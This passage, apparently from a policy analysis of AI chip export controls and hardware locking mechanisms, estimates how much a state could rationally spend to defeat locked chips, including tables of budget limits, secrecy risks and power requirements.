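An attack is harder to keep secret when more people are involved. If each participant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it, a project of 100 people has a 9.5% chance of exposure and one of 1,000 has a 63% chance. A state that has openly rejected the restrictions can ignore this risk, but one that still depends on foreign suppliers might reduce its expected punishment more by keeping the project small than by spending more on it.

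Hiding the chips once they are running may be easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips each. The worked example would need 40 such clusters, although training one model across them would be much harder than in a single building. CSIS suggests that China could hide the electricity use of larger clusters by placing them near aluminium smelters or hydroelectric dams, and that the United States might not discover a major Chinese advance until one or two years later. If the contest ended before then, the threat of punishment would not deter a state that expected to win.

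Chips also need electricity. Including cooling and the rest of their servers, 200,000 H100s would use about 280 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls secretly supplying hundreds of megawatts difficult but feasible, and notes that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. Four years of that progress would cut the power needed for the same computing to about 43 megawatts. A state that already runs governed chips at full power under a licence has the electricity to run them after unlocking them. In other cases, a power shortage lowers W, because unlocked chips are worth very little without electricity. It lowers the value of smuggled chips for the same reason.

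Over time, the substitutes may also become harder to buy. CSIS argues that a mix of smuggled, legally imported and domestic chips will not be enough once a frontier model needs millions of them. If so, the cost of the next substitute will rise steeply for a state trying to stay near the frontier, and its attack budget will rise too. Cheaper training methods could prevent this, which is why CSIS expects China to pursue them.

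### What each case implies

The next table combines the accounts of AI and the evidence from earlier sections. It gives the attack budget's upper limit for 200,000 chips, assuming even odds and no penalty. The substitute costs $10 billion unless noted otherwise.

| Case | Prize (V) | Sharpness (r) | Cost of delay (L) | Limit on the attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage within a year, equal rival | $10 trillion | 4 | Substitute arrives too late | $243 billion |
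| The same, rival five times larger | $10 trillion | 4 | Substitute arrives too late | $1.7 billion |
| Normal technology | Little or none | Irrelevant | $2.4 billion for 18 months | $3 billion |
| RAND's growing lead, equal rival | $10 trillion (assumed) | 1 at the end of the contest | $174 billion for 18 months | $92 billion |
| Fear of losing control, equal rival | $10 trillion, with a $100 trillion catastrophe | 1 | Assumes no timely substitute | Zero to $298 billion |
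| Smuggling prices | Unknown | Unknown | Small if sellers deliver | $5 billion to $15 billion |
| Beijing's refusal of H200s | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently small | At most $3.75 billion |
| Chip designers' assumption | Not given | Not given | Not given | $1 billion |

The first two rows show that the same belief can justify budgets that differ by a factor of more than 100, depending on how far behind the state is. In the row on losing control, the budget is zero if the state is reckless and its rival is careful, and highest if it is the other way round.

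The rows on smuggling and on Beijing's refusal are based on the prices of substitutes, so they limit the budget of even a state that values compute very highly, provided it can get enough chips from those substitutes. The row on Beijing's refusal depends on the H200s in Hong Kong, which Beijing could let in by issuing permits. If those chips were sold elsewhere and the smuggling routes closed, Beijing's limit could rise suddenly without any change in what its leaders believe, so the $3.75 billion shouldn't be read as what Beijing thinks the compute is worth.

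The $1 billion assumption is lower than every other limit in the table except zero. But it is an estimate of what a state would actually spend, while the other limits are the most a state could rationally spend. A state may well spend less than $1 billion on an attack for which it could justify spending $3 billion.

### Whether the budget is effectively unbounded

If the prize is finite, there is a limit to what a state would spend on an attack, because W can't exceed V. Even if the prize is infinite, a state shouldn't pay more than $10 billion for an attack if it can immediately get an equally good substitute for that amount. If every substitute would come too late, an infinite prize removes the limit from the formula, but the state still has finite money and engineers, and other uses for them.

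A more careful version of the claim is that the budget exceeds any cost a designer can impose. The strongest case for this is a state that is level with its rival, expects a sharp contest to end soon and has no other way to get chips in time. It values the 200,000 chips at $942 billion, before allowing for the time the attack takes. If the design cost $100,000 per chip to defeat, the attack would cost $20 billion, and the state should go ahead if it sees more than about a 2% chance of success. If a single flaw unlocked every chip and cost $1 billion to find, a chance of about one in 900 would be enough.

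*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also argues that without a major effort, mechanisms built into AI chips will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair, especially if the mechanisms are complex. Chips designed mainly for speed leave less room for security, and their makers have commercial reasons not to delay them. Removing the flaws might mean replacing millions of chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so one successful attack could cost the defender far more than it cost the attacker.

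This is a good argument against relying on price alone to deter that state, but it doesn't apply to every state that talks about a race. A prompt $10 billion substitute reduces the state's limit to $5 billion at even odds, and a distant follower in the same sharp contest has a limit of $3.7 billion even without a substitute. Designers could plausibly make an attack cost that much, at least if the state has to unlock each chip separately.

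The defender may also be willing to pay more. If both sides value the prize at $10 trillion, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains from the extra chips, so it has as much reason to prevent the attack as the attacker has to attempt it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests separating the verification hardware from the AI chips, so that engineers can design each for its own purpose. That might cost billions of dollars, but a government that thought $942 billion was at stake should consider it cheap. Even so, it might not spend the money before an attack had happened.

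A state can also have a high budget and a low chance of success. Suppose no single flaw unlocks every chip, and a machine needs a day to unlock each one. A hundred machines could unlock about 18,000 chips in six months, and unlocking all 200,000 in that time would take about 1,100 machines. With a hundred, the state would still consider the attack worthwhile, because 18,000 chips are worth tens of billions of dollars to it. But after six months it would have added less than 1% to its compute, instead of the 10% it would gain from all 200,000.
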